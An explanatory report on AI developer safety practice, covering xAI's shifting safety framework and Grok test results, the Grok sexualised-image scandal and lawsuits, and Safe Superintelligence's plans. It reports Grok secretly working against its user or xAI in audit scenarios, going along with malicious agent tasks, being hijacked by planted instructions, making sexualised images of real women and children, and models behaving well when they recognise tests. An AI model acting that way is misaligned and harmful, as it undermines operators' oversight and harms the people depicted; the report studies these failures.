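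xAI has run a test that bears more directly on loss of control. For Grok 4.20 it used an automated auditing tool that builds detailed scenarios, gives the model the power to act in them and watches what it does. In some, the people in charge were planning something monstrous, such as deliberately flooding a village, and the question was whether Grok would secretly work against them. It acted against the user in 14 percent of these scenarios, down from 23 percent for Grok 4, and against xAI in 4 percent, down from 12. Many people would sympathise with an AI that tried to save the village. But an AI that overrules its operators when it judges them wicked enough is relying on its own judgement, which could be mistaken.

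xAI never set a limit for this test, and its cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 do not report it. It set none for misuse by agents either, where Grok 4.20 did much worse than Grok 4. On AgentHarm, a set of plainly malicious jobs such as fraud and harassment, Grok 4.20 went along with 30 percent, compared with 14 percent for Grok 4. On AgentDojo, which measures how often attackers can hijack a model by planting instructions in the material it reads, the attacks succeeded 33 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent. xAI may have used different system prompts for the two models, which could explain part of the gap. xAI still concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models, and under the framework it was entitled to release it.

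### The limits disappear

xAI has revised the framework twice. It finished the first revision on December 30, 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. That law obliges large AI developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. In the new version xAI (2025) kept both limits and adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured and explicitly includes an AI evading its developer's control. It also said it would review risks such as evading oversight before using a model widely inside the company. The staff it calls "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing each risk, would carry out periodic audits. In effect they would be checking their own work.

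The second revision took effect on June 30, 2026, and is better in some ways. xAI (2026) now organises its rules around the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. It adds harmful manipulation to the dangers it covers, treats hacking as a core risk, and plans for attempts by state-backed spies to steal its models. The earlier versions promised protection only against other thieves. xAI also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The earlier versions restricted only release, not development.

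But xAI no longer gives the two numerical limits or names the tests. It refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without specifying any. A promise to stop when the risk becomes unacceptable means little to outsiders if the company alone decides what is acceptable and does not publish the standard.

The next model cards show the effect. In July xAI described Grok 4.5's MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". In August xAI reported that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge and cited the framework for their definitions, but the June framework contains no such thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on the virology test, about three times the average for expert virologists, though xAI has cautioned that such averages probably understate what a specialist can do on a familiar problem. xAI may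 well have thresholds in an internal document, but nobody outside the company can check whether 67.4 percent was close to a threshold.

xAI does not explain in the June framework why it removed the numbers. Failure to meet them is an unlikely reason. With all its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9 percent of dangerous biology questions and 96.7 percent of dangerous chemistry questions, so it let through 2 or 3 in 100 when the old limit allowed almost 5. Those may not be the same questions as before, but the later models seem to be comfortably inside the old rules. A more plausible explanation is legal. Missing a published number was merely embarrassing in August 2025, but under California's law it could lead to a fine. If so, a law meant to make companies keep their safety promises has given at least one of them a reason to promise less precisely.

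### Reports that came late

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing its test results, which would have let outsiders judge the model before too many people depended on it. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that the company claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless", and Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, also criticised it. Both work for competitors, and Dataconomy notes that Google and OpenAI had themselves faced criticism for late reports and hurried tests. But those two companies usually did publish their reports, whereas xAI at that point had never published a model card.

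When the Grok 4 card appeared about six weeks later, the critics looked more justified. xAI wrote that its greatest concern was the model's expert-level biology. Without safeguards, Grok 4 found 47 percent of the mistakes in laboratory protocols, compared with 38 percent for human experts, and the version on xAI's website scored 71 percent on the virology test. According to the card, instructions in the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI apparently added those instructions only in late August. If so, the public used Grok 4 for its first weeks without one of the main protections xAI later described.

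| Model | Available to the public | Model card | Within the MASK limit then in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | August 20, 2025 | No limit at release |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | August 26, 2025 | No |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | November 17, 2025 | Yes, by one point |
| Grok 4.20 | In beta by February 2026 | April 7, 2026 | Yes, on a modified test |
| Grok 4.5 | July 9, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | No published limit |
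| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | No published limit |

The delay with Grok 4.5 was short, but by then a law, SB 53, required developers to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model. Musk had announced that the public would get Grok 4.5 on July 9, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), and the card is dated July 14. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken the law. Five days probably made no difference to anyone's safety, but publishing a document on time is about the easiest safety commitment an AI company can make, and xAI's record on it gives little reason to expect that it would keep a harder one.

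xAI handled the release of Grok 4.6 better. It published the model card on the day of the release, August 12 (xAI, *Introducing Grok 4.6*, 2026), and five days later issued a revision that listed its corrections, including one to the MASK result. The company gave outside testers a version without safeguards, and they confirmed its findings about the model's hacking ability. On xAI's own test of hacking requests, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 percent of those it should have refused, compared with 35.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused none of the harmless ones. The result suggests that xAI's safeguards against misuse have become much better since 2025, though a company's own test tends to favor its own model.

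xAI writes that the primary purpose of both of the summer's cards is to describe what the models can do, which is a different emphasis from the earlier cards. In a section on speeding up AI research, xAI says it told an early version of Grok 4.6 to make xAI's chat service run faster. In five hours the model tried 297 changes and submitted seven. xAI put three of them into use, for gains of a few percent. xAI presents the episode purely as an achievement, though many researchers think AI that improves AI is one of the more likely ways to lose control, because progress could outpace people's ability to check it.

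Grok 4.7 followed on September 21. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports the company's claim that the model set records for blocking malicious requests on two tests, one of which is xAI's own. xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to publish a detailed model card for every frontier model, so the same standard will apply to Grok 4.8. Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, reports that the model had no official release date on December 6, though Musk had spoken in November of a limited rollout to some users of Grok Bot. Even a limited rollout gives some of the public access to a model, and xAI's practice with betas has been to publish the card after the rollout.

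### Outside ratings

Independent graders have rated xAI well below the leading labs. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has a panel of experts grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. The panel looks at how each company assesses risk, what harm its products already do, its safety framework, its plans for controlling much more capable AI, its governance and how much it tells the public. In the December 2025 edition, xAI and Meta each got a D, while Google DeepMind got a C and Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its letter, so the institute has no obvious reason to be harsh on his company. In the July 2026 edition, no company scored above a C+, according to the Center for AI Safety.

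SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compares AI companies with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have long managed serious dangers. It rated xAI's risk management "very weak" before the August 2025 framework existed, so the rating applies to the earlier draft, which still had blanks. The framework's two limits should have raised xAI's rating, and removing them should have lowered it.

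Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) assesses only whether Grok is suitable for teenagers, and rates its overall risk "Unacceptable". Testers at the organisation, which reviews media for families, found that teenagers could easily reach features meant for adults, including companions designed for erotic roleplay. Grok gave detailed explanations of dangerous ideas even in "Kids Mode". xAI's framework does not cover these problems because it deals with catastrophes. A company can be good at preventing bioterrorism without being good at protecting teenagers, or the reverse, but both depend on whether it tests a product before people use it.

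These ratings mostly measure what companies write down and disclose, so they would underrate a careful lab that discloses little and overrate one that doesn't follow its own well-written policies. An account from inside xAI would help to settle which of these describes it.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

One such account, still unproven, is now before a California court. Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok and left xAI in September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX on June 9, 2026, days before SpaceX went public. According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, Kim claims to have been dismissed for raising safety concerns.

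According to the complaint, Kim was a leading voice for safety inside xAI and repeatedly criticised the company for not making it a priority. Kim particularly feared that Grok would stir up discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Kim argues that Grok confirmed the first fear when it compared itself to Hitler. Kim also claims whistleblower status because neglecting these dangers may have broken laws on consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives, among others. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when the report appeared on June 11.

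The allegation about weapons is the more serious one, and the public record supports it only in part. Grok 4 did have expert-level ability in biology, and xAI does seem to have added some of its protections after the release. These facts fit Kim's account, but they also fit the possibility that xAI was working on the problem and released the model too early. Internal messages could show which is true, if the case gets far enough for Kim's lawyers to obtain them.

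xAI had addressed this kind of dispute in writing. A few weeks before Kim left, it promised in the August 2025 framework that employees could anonymously report breaches of its rules, "with protections from retaliation". It repeated the promise that December. The version that took effect three weeks after Kim sued leaves it out. xAI may simply have dropped the passage while rewriting the document to fit the European code, and SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI companies whatever their employers' frameworks promise.

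## What happened when Grok was used to make sexual images of real people?

Kim left xAI in September 2025. Around New Year 2026, users of X used Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them barely dressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could examine this safety failure without seeing xAI's internal messages.

### The "spicy" setting

xAI had already chosen to offer sexual content. By August 2025 its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, had a "spicy" setting that could turn AI-generated pictures into nude videos. The Consumer Federation of America and 15 other groups asked every state attorney general, 93 federal prosecutors' offices and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform*. They accused xAI of enabling fake nudes of celebrities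 and private citizens, which people could use for blackmail. xAI therefore had a public warning about four months before the surge on X.

### Two weeks on X

In late December Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images on the site with one click. Use of the feature rose quickly on December 29, and interest jumped on December 31, when Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from December 31, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

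Grok replies publicly on X, so a woman who posted an ordinary photograph could find a sexualised copy of it in the replies. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that a surge of traffic over four days had brought the highest engagement in X's history, but he did not mention the images.

The most widely quoted figures come from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. The centre estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the eleven days to January 8, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that time. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. The researchers used another AI-assisted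 process to find sexualised images of children, then checked by hand whether the person was clearly under 18. They found 101 such images, half a percent of the sample, and applied both percentages to the 4.6 million.

With a random sample that large, chance alone would rarely move the 65 percent by more than one point. The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images. The usual margin of error for sampling gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the AI tools add more uncertainty. The tool for sexualised images had an F1 score of 95 percent, a measure that combines how many such images it misses with how many it flags wrongly. The estimate for children is more likely to be too low than too high, because checking by hand would have removed false alarms but not found images the software had missed, and the researchers left out teenagers whose age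 was unclear.

The centre's method of counting matters more than these errors. It classed an image as sexualised if the person was in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so Musk's bikini picture would qualify. It did not see the users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether the person had consented, whether the original was already sexual, or whether an original existed. Three million is therefore not a count of victims, and many of the 23,000 images of children may not have been illegal.

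Musk sued the centre in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case and an appeal was pending in January, so a sceptic might want figures from someone else. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of Grok's images, checked some by hand, and conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The centre's total includes men and children, but its figure for women alone was similar, at almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Neither estimate covers images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

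### Images of children

On January 14 Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero", in a post quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). He added that Grok makes images only when users ask, refuses to produce anything illegal, and might do something unexpected if someone hacked its prompts.

A week earlier the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, had reported criminal images on a dark web forum, including topless pictures of girls. The foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) attributes them to Grok only on the word of the forum's users. Better evidence came in September from the Canadian Center for Child Protection, which reviewed links to Grok's images and found 65 cases in which the chatbot had made sexualised or exploitative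 images of children, some of them sexually explicit. Users had also given Grok clothed photographs of known abuse victims to alter, according to The Indian Express' *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X*, a New York Times report. Musk may not have known of such images in January, but his assurance that Grok would refuse to make them was wrong.

### What the restrictions did

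xAI first limited image-making on X to paying users, on January 8. On January 14 it went further and said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. The second step had a large effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by a research group that had been sampling Grok's output, reports that about half of the images in its first sample showed people in minimal clothing and that the share had fallen below 10 percent by January 13 and 14. Some of that fall must have come before the second step, so the paywall probably helped too. The 65 cases that the Canadian centre found all date from before X stopped the account from making such images.

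The restrictions had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that people could still make sexual images privately in the app and on the website. AI Forensics found that the app and website produced far more explicit images than X did. Twenty-nine percent of the images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had identified were still online on January 15. NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* reports that in early February, Reuters reporters told Grok that the people in their photographs did not consent, and Grok still made sexualised images of those people.

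In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on Grok's platform. That is a failure to remove them, but it doesn't show that Grok was still making new ones.

### Blocks and investigations

In January, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Both blocks were temporary.

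Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its global revenue. By October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law, but had not reached a provisional view. The investigation covers X's duty to protect people from illegal content, including how X assessed the risk beforehand and handled complaints. It does not cover images made in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act has gaps in how it treats chatbots.

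Ofcom did obtain some changes without a ruling. xAI restricted sexual images of real people in the Grok app, and later blocked people in Britain from making or viewing pornography there. X also closed a gap that had let accounts see pornography without proving their users' age. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British privacy law, has opened an investigation too, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

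The European Commission called the images "illegal" and "appalling". RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the Commission's case against X falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content.

In the United States, the response came mostly from the states. In January, California ordered xAI to stop and to confirm within five days what it was doing about the problem, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. A month later the two sides were still talking, and Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that xAI had deflected responsibility, BusinessWorld reported. Thirty-five attorneys general also sent the company a letter asking it to remove the images and let all X users decide whether Grok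 could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico signed that letter and have since sued.

### What the states allege

Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026, the first states to do so. *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes* (Gantert, 2026) lists the defendants in Virginia's case as SpaceX, X and two companies in SpaceX's AI business. Virginia alleges that they removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, and that limiting the feature to paying users merely made the abuse profitable. The complaint, quoted in Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, cites instructions that xAI had published. These allegedly told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage"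 or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage.

New Mexico followed on December 1, suing xAI, X, SpaceX and Musk personally. The state alleges in its 83-page complaint that Grok made dozens of sexual images of New Mexicans, both adults and children, without their consent (Vikram, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*). The allegation most damaging to xAI's reputation as a safety-framed lab is that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the company and Musk that Grok tended to make such material, sometimes without being asked, and that managers dismissed or ignored them. The state also says that xAI tried to make Grok more inclined to produce sexual content when it updated the model (Infobae, 2026, *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños*).

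New Mexico wants a permanent injunction, the profits from the alleged conduct and $5,000 for each wilful violation, according to News' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). Suing Musk personally matters because hardly anyone inside SpaceX can hold him to account.

No court has ruled on any of these claims. The published instructions are easy to check, but proving that managers ignored their staff will require internal messages or testimony. All three suits also rely on consumer protection law. A state could therefore win by showing that the companies misled people about Grok's safety, without the court deciding how much testing the law requires of an AI company.

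More than a dozen people have also filed private lawsuits over images of themselves, and in September a judge refused to pause a proposed class action in California or move it to Texas. British MP Jess Asato is suing SpaceX, which argues that an obviously fictitious AI image cannot breach anyone's privacy. New Mexico, by contrast, says Grok posts images that look like real nude photographs.

### The company's reply

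xAI blames the people who asked for the images. In its November statement it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither it nor explicit images of real people made without consent had any place on X or in Grok. The company says that "bad actors" deliberately worked around its safeguards, that it promptly tightened them, and that it now screens every request and every finished image automatically. It reports offenders to the police, and SpaceX is suing at least two people it accuses of using Grok to make child abuse material. xAI is also fighting one of the states. In July it sued to block a Minnesota law that allows penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use of certain AI tools.

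Until mid-January, Grok's public account would edit a photo of a stranger to show them in a bikini if a user asked, so those users had no safeguard to defeat. Musk also advertised the feature with a bikini picture of his own. People who ask for such images are responsible for what they do, but determined rule-breaking does not explain the surge well.

### Evidence about graver risks

The episode is fairly strong evidence about how xAI handles warnings, even if New Mexico never proves that managers ignored their staff. The consumer groups' public complaint described much the same abuse months in advance, and xAI then offered image editing to every X user.

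Undressing strangers is one of the most obvious misuses of a one-click photo editor, and a tester could have tried it in minutes. Either nobody at xAI tried it, or somebody did and the company released the feature anyway. If New Mexico is right that testers raised concerns, hiring more testers would not have helped unless someone had the authority to delay the release.

xAI also cut the number of such images on X within days once governments objected, so the fix was probably available before the release. xAI had reasons to wait, since the images came during a period of record traffic. In January it said that it had blocked images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", and Musk described Grok's principle as obeying the law of each country. That leaves little to restrain the company where the law is silent, as it mostly still is about the dangers of much more capable AI.

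xAI may have been lax about sexual images because it wanted a permissive product, a motive that wouldn't extend to helping people make nerve gas. Its later models refuse nearly all dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, which is a good reason not to infer from the images that its protections against weapons are equally poor. But xAI also seems to have added some of Grok 4's protections against such questions only after releasing the model. A company can withdraw an image feature after two weeks, though this doesn't undo the harm to the people already pictured. Restricting a model two weeks after it helped someone release a pathogen would be far too late.

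The images are very weak evidence about whether xAI could align a superintelligence. Grok mostly did what its users asked, and xAI's failure was allowing it to. New Mexico claims that Grok sometimes made sexual material unasked. If true, that would be a flaw in the model's own behaviour, but a crude one that people could see at once. Nothing in this case suggests that Grok hid its aims or resisted correction, which would matter far more in a superintelligence.

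## What did Safe Superintelligence promise, and how does it expect to make AI safe?

Safe Superintelligence has never released a product. Its founders planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so that customers and competitors could not rush them into releasing something dangerous. Sutskever came to this plan after more than eight years at OpenAI, where he saw a research lab turn into a product company and then failed to remove its chief executive.

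### From OpenAI to SSI

Sutskever became known for making AI more capable. As a graduate student in Toronto, he built the image-recognition system AlexNet with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, and its success in 2012 persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* credits him with the idea behind OpenAI's GPT models, that larger models with more data and compute would be far more capable. By 2022 he was also talking about how AI should feel about people. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he said at OpenAI's holiday party that year, "Our goal is to make a mankind-loving AGI."

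In 2023 Sutskever began co-leading OpenAI's new superalignment team, which was set up to find ways to control AI much smarter than its makers. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI was pursuing revenue. JNS reports that this left Sutskever and his team with fewer resources to study the risks of advanced AI.

Sutskever's testimony at Musk's trial about the board's removal of Altman in November 2023 focused more on Altman's conduct than on safety. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026) reports that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He tied this to safety only loosely, saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Globes'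 *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* instead describes the removal as an ideological dispute, in which Sutskever wanted to limit the models and Altman wanted a profitable company.

The complaint was mainly about whether anyone could trust Altman as leader. Sutskever and Brockman had told him six years earlier, in 2017, that they could not fully trust his judgement. Other directors and executives testified that he had resisted the board's oversight, ABC7 News reported. Altman replied that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

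Sutskever's document was weaker evidence than its length suggests. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that most or all of its screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that he had believed her without checking with the other people involved. He said he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters. He sent the document only to the independent directors because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear", according to Marketing AI Institute. Sutskever had little to gain by exaggerating at the trial, though, because his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by then and a win for Musk would probably have reduced its value.

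Altman's removal lasted less than a week. Microsoft offered to hire him, Brockman and other employees. The remaining directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever says he was "not excited" about it and remembers other directors being more supportive, though one of them has publicly disputed this. He then signed a letter calling for Altman's return because, according to his testimony reported by Fortune (2026), he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. By his account, Helen Toner, another director, had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. He thought that could be true in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

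OpenAI's nonprofit board had kept the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, which was meant to protect the mission from investors. When the directors used it, they found that removing Altman would mean losing most of the company he ran. Sutskever left in May 2024. In June he announced SSI with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, as Hetzner (2024) reported.

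Sutskever designed a lab without customers, though after all he had been through, he might have been expected to design one with stronger checks on its boss. SSI's founding statement is about commercial pressure and leaves out who would control a superintelligence and who could overrule that person. He seems to have become pessimistic about this. In the deposition, he said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be good at power, and choosing that person will be a lot like choosing between politicians.

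### The founding statement

In its 223-word statement, Safe Superintelligence calls itself the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders promise "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". A company that sells a chatbot has to keep up with its rivals' improvements, and it needs engineers, salespeople and computers to serve its users. SSI would avoid these demands. Its business model would leave safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", so the company could "scale in peace".

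The founders never explained the business model. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how SSI would make money. Sutskever said that SSI was focusing on research and that the answer "will reveal itself". SSI's insulation from commercial pressure therefore depends on investors who are willing to wait, and nothing in the founders' statement obliges them to. In August 2026 Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product.

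The opening line is "Superintelligence is within reach", but Sutskever has since been less confident. He told Patel that a system that could learn as well as a person, and become superhuman as a result, was perhaps 5 to 20 years away. He also said that nobody yet knows how to build one.

The founders' most important promise is to push capabilities forward "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead at all times. Taken literally, this would require SSI to slow down or stop whenever safety fell behind. But the founders don't say so, and they name no event that would make them stop. In its Charter, OpenAI also said it intended to be at the cutting edge of capabilities for the sake of safety, but it found staying at the cutting edge much easier than keeping to that purpose.

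### What "ahead" could mean

Safety and capability can't be measured in the same unit. A lab can report that its new model solves twice as many problems as the last one, but it has no scale for measuring whether its safeguards are twice as advanced.

The founders may have meant that SSI would not train a more powerful system until it had a way to control that system and evidence that the method worked. Anthropic's original promise to pause worked in much the same way. This would be a demanding rule and the easiest one to check, because SSI could write down in advance what evidence it needed before its next large training run, and outside reviewers could see whether it waited. But a method may work on today's system and fail on a more capable one, and SSI might find this out only after building the new system.

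Or they may have meant a margin, with safeguards strong enough for a more dangerous system than the one SSI has. Engineers can design a bridge for several times its expected load because they understand how steel fails and can load a beam until it breaks. But AI tests mostly find the failures that testers thought to look for, and a model may behave well because it recognises a test, as xAI admits about its own. The margin would be hardest to measure with a superintelligence, which would presumably be very good at working out what its testers wanted to see.

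A much weaker version of the promise would be for SSI to give safety more researchers or more compute than capabilities. Outsiders could check this if SSI let them, but the resources given to a problem are a poor measure of whether it has been solved. SSI has not said which version it means, so even a sympathetic observer cannot tell whether it is keeping the promise.

### Why Sutskever thinks current AI falls short

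SSI has not published any method for building a superintelligence or making one safe. By the autumn of 2026 it had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. The interview with Patel is the fullest account of Sutskever's thinking, and it consists of a diagnosis of current AI's problems and some hopes about what might be better.

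Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling". Companies had found that pre-training a bigger network on more text with more compute reliably gave a better model, and they liked this recipe because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But the supply of text is finite. He thinks making everything a hundred times larger would certainly change AI, but he doubts it would transform it. Companies have turned to reinforcement learning, which uses a great deal of compute for fairly little learning because a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a single score. Sutskever concludes that AI is back in an "age of research", in which progress depends on new ideas.

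Above all, he wants a new way to make models generalise, meaning apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. He says they do this "dramatically worse than people". A model can score very well on a hard programming test, yet introduce a second bug when it fixes a user's first, then bring back the first when it fixes the second. He describes two students to explain this. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and will probably have the better career. Today's models resemble the first student but are more extreme, partly because companies design the training with the tests in mind.

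Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in seeing and moving, which our ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is so good. But our distant ancestors didn't write software or do algebra, and people still learn both from far fewer examples than a model needs. He infers that people have a better general way of learning than models do. He concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make this way of learning harder to copy.

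Part of the human advantage may be what researchers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it before the game ends. Sutskever suspects that emotions serve a similar purpose in people. He mentions a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and stayed articulate and good at puzzles, but could take hours to choose a pair of socks. Still, he thinks a value function would mainly make training faster. When Patel asked how to get a machine to generalise like a person, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail".

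A year later, the evidence on Sutskever's diagnosis is mixed. He predicted that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out", while METR's study of Anthropic found progress speeding up. But METR measured well-specified tasks, where Sutskever would expect existing methods to do well, and his claim is about tasks that are less well specified.

### Learning on the job

Sutskever also defines superintelligence differently from most of the field. He says the term AGI misled people into imagining a finished mind that can already do every job. Humans aren't generally intelligent by that standard, because they start out knowing little and learn as they go. He would build something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", very eager but not very knowledgeable, and send it out to become a programmer or a doctor.

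Patel pointed out that copies of the system could learn thousands of jobs at once and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. The result, he argued, would in practice be a superintelligence, even if it never improved its own code. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible, and thought that differences in countries' rules would affect how fast it came.

Releasing a system that continues to learn makes SSI's promise harder to keep. A developer can test a fixed model before release and know that customers will get the same model, but a system that is still learning can develop new abilities and behaviors after testing ends. SSI would need either safeguards that still work as the system changes or continued testing for as long as anyone uses it.

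The press has gone well beyond what Sutskever said. According to JNS, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed people close to the company who said he had told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb". In August 2026 Globes reported that SSI had apparently built a model that updates its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, while it reads a document. Existing models hold new information only temporarily. Globes relied on unnamed experts' opinions and a post by a researcher who claimed to have used an anonymous company's model. The story fits Sutskever's interest in continual learning, which may be why people believed it, but it would also be easy to invent from the interview. Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, had said that a launch was imminent, but none followed.

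### An AI that cares about sentient life

Sutskever thinks companies have become fixated on self-improving AI. He would rather they build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning any being that can feel. He believes this may be easier than making an AI care about humans alone, because the AI will be sentient too. People seem to understand others with the same parts of the brain they use to understand themselves, because that is efficient. He thinks this leads to empathy, including some for animals. An AI might come to care about other sentient beings in the same way.

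This is a better goal than Musk's curiosity. A curious AI could keep people in miserable conditions to see what happened, but an AI that cared how they felt would have a reason not to. The argument that this goal would be easy to achieve is much less convincing. Nobody knows whether AI systems will be sentient, but Sutskever assumes they will be. Understanding other minds by analogy with one's own can help with deceiving them as well as caring about them. Human empathy for animals is not an encouraging precedent, given how people treat most of the animals they eat, and Sutskever himself admits that it may not be strong enough.

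Patel objected that if AI systems are sentient, there could eventually be trillions or quadrillions of them, and humans would be a tiny minority of the beings such an AI cared about. It might reasonably decide that the planet's resources would do more good elsewhere. Sutskever granted that his criterion might not be the best one and suggested including it in a short list of ideas that companies could consult when the time came. He also said that if a sufficiently powerful system pursued even a sensible aim very single-mindedly, "we might not like the results".

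He first suggested not building an AI that relentlessly pursues one reward. People, by contrast, tire of one goal and move on to another, and governments with separate branches spend much of their energy opposing themselves. He also suggested capping the power of the strongest systems, perhaps by agreement, though he was not sure how. His former colleagues Altman and Brockman have since supported the idea. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up. A cap would make errors in an AI's values easier to survive, but SSI cannot impose one on anybody else.

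Sutskever expects several companies to build superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks things could go well for quite a while if the first few systems all care about sentient life. He is less comfortable about what comes afterwards, because people might stop taking part in their own affairs if everyone had a personal AI that earned their money, argued for their interests in politics and sent them a short report. The only lasting solution he could offer was for people to become partly AI through brain implants, which he said he didn't like.

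The most important part is how to make an AI care about anything, and for this he has a hope but no technique. He suggests that alignment is difficult because AI systems learn human values unreliably and then pursue them unreliably, and that both may be cases of poor generalisation. If so, a system that generalised as well as a person might also be much easier to align. He calls the question "unanswerable" for now.

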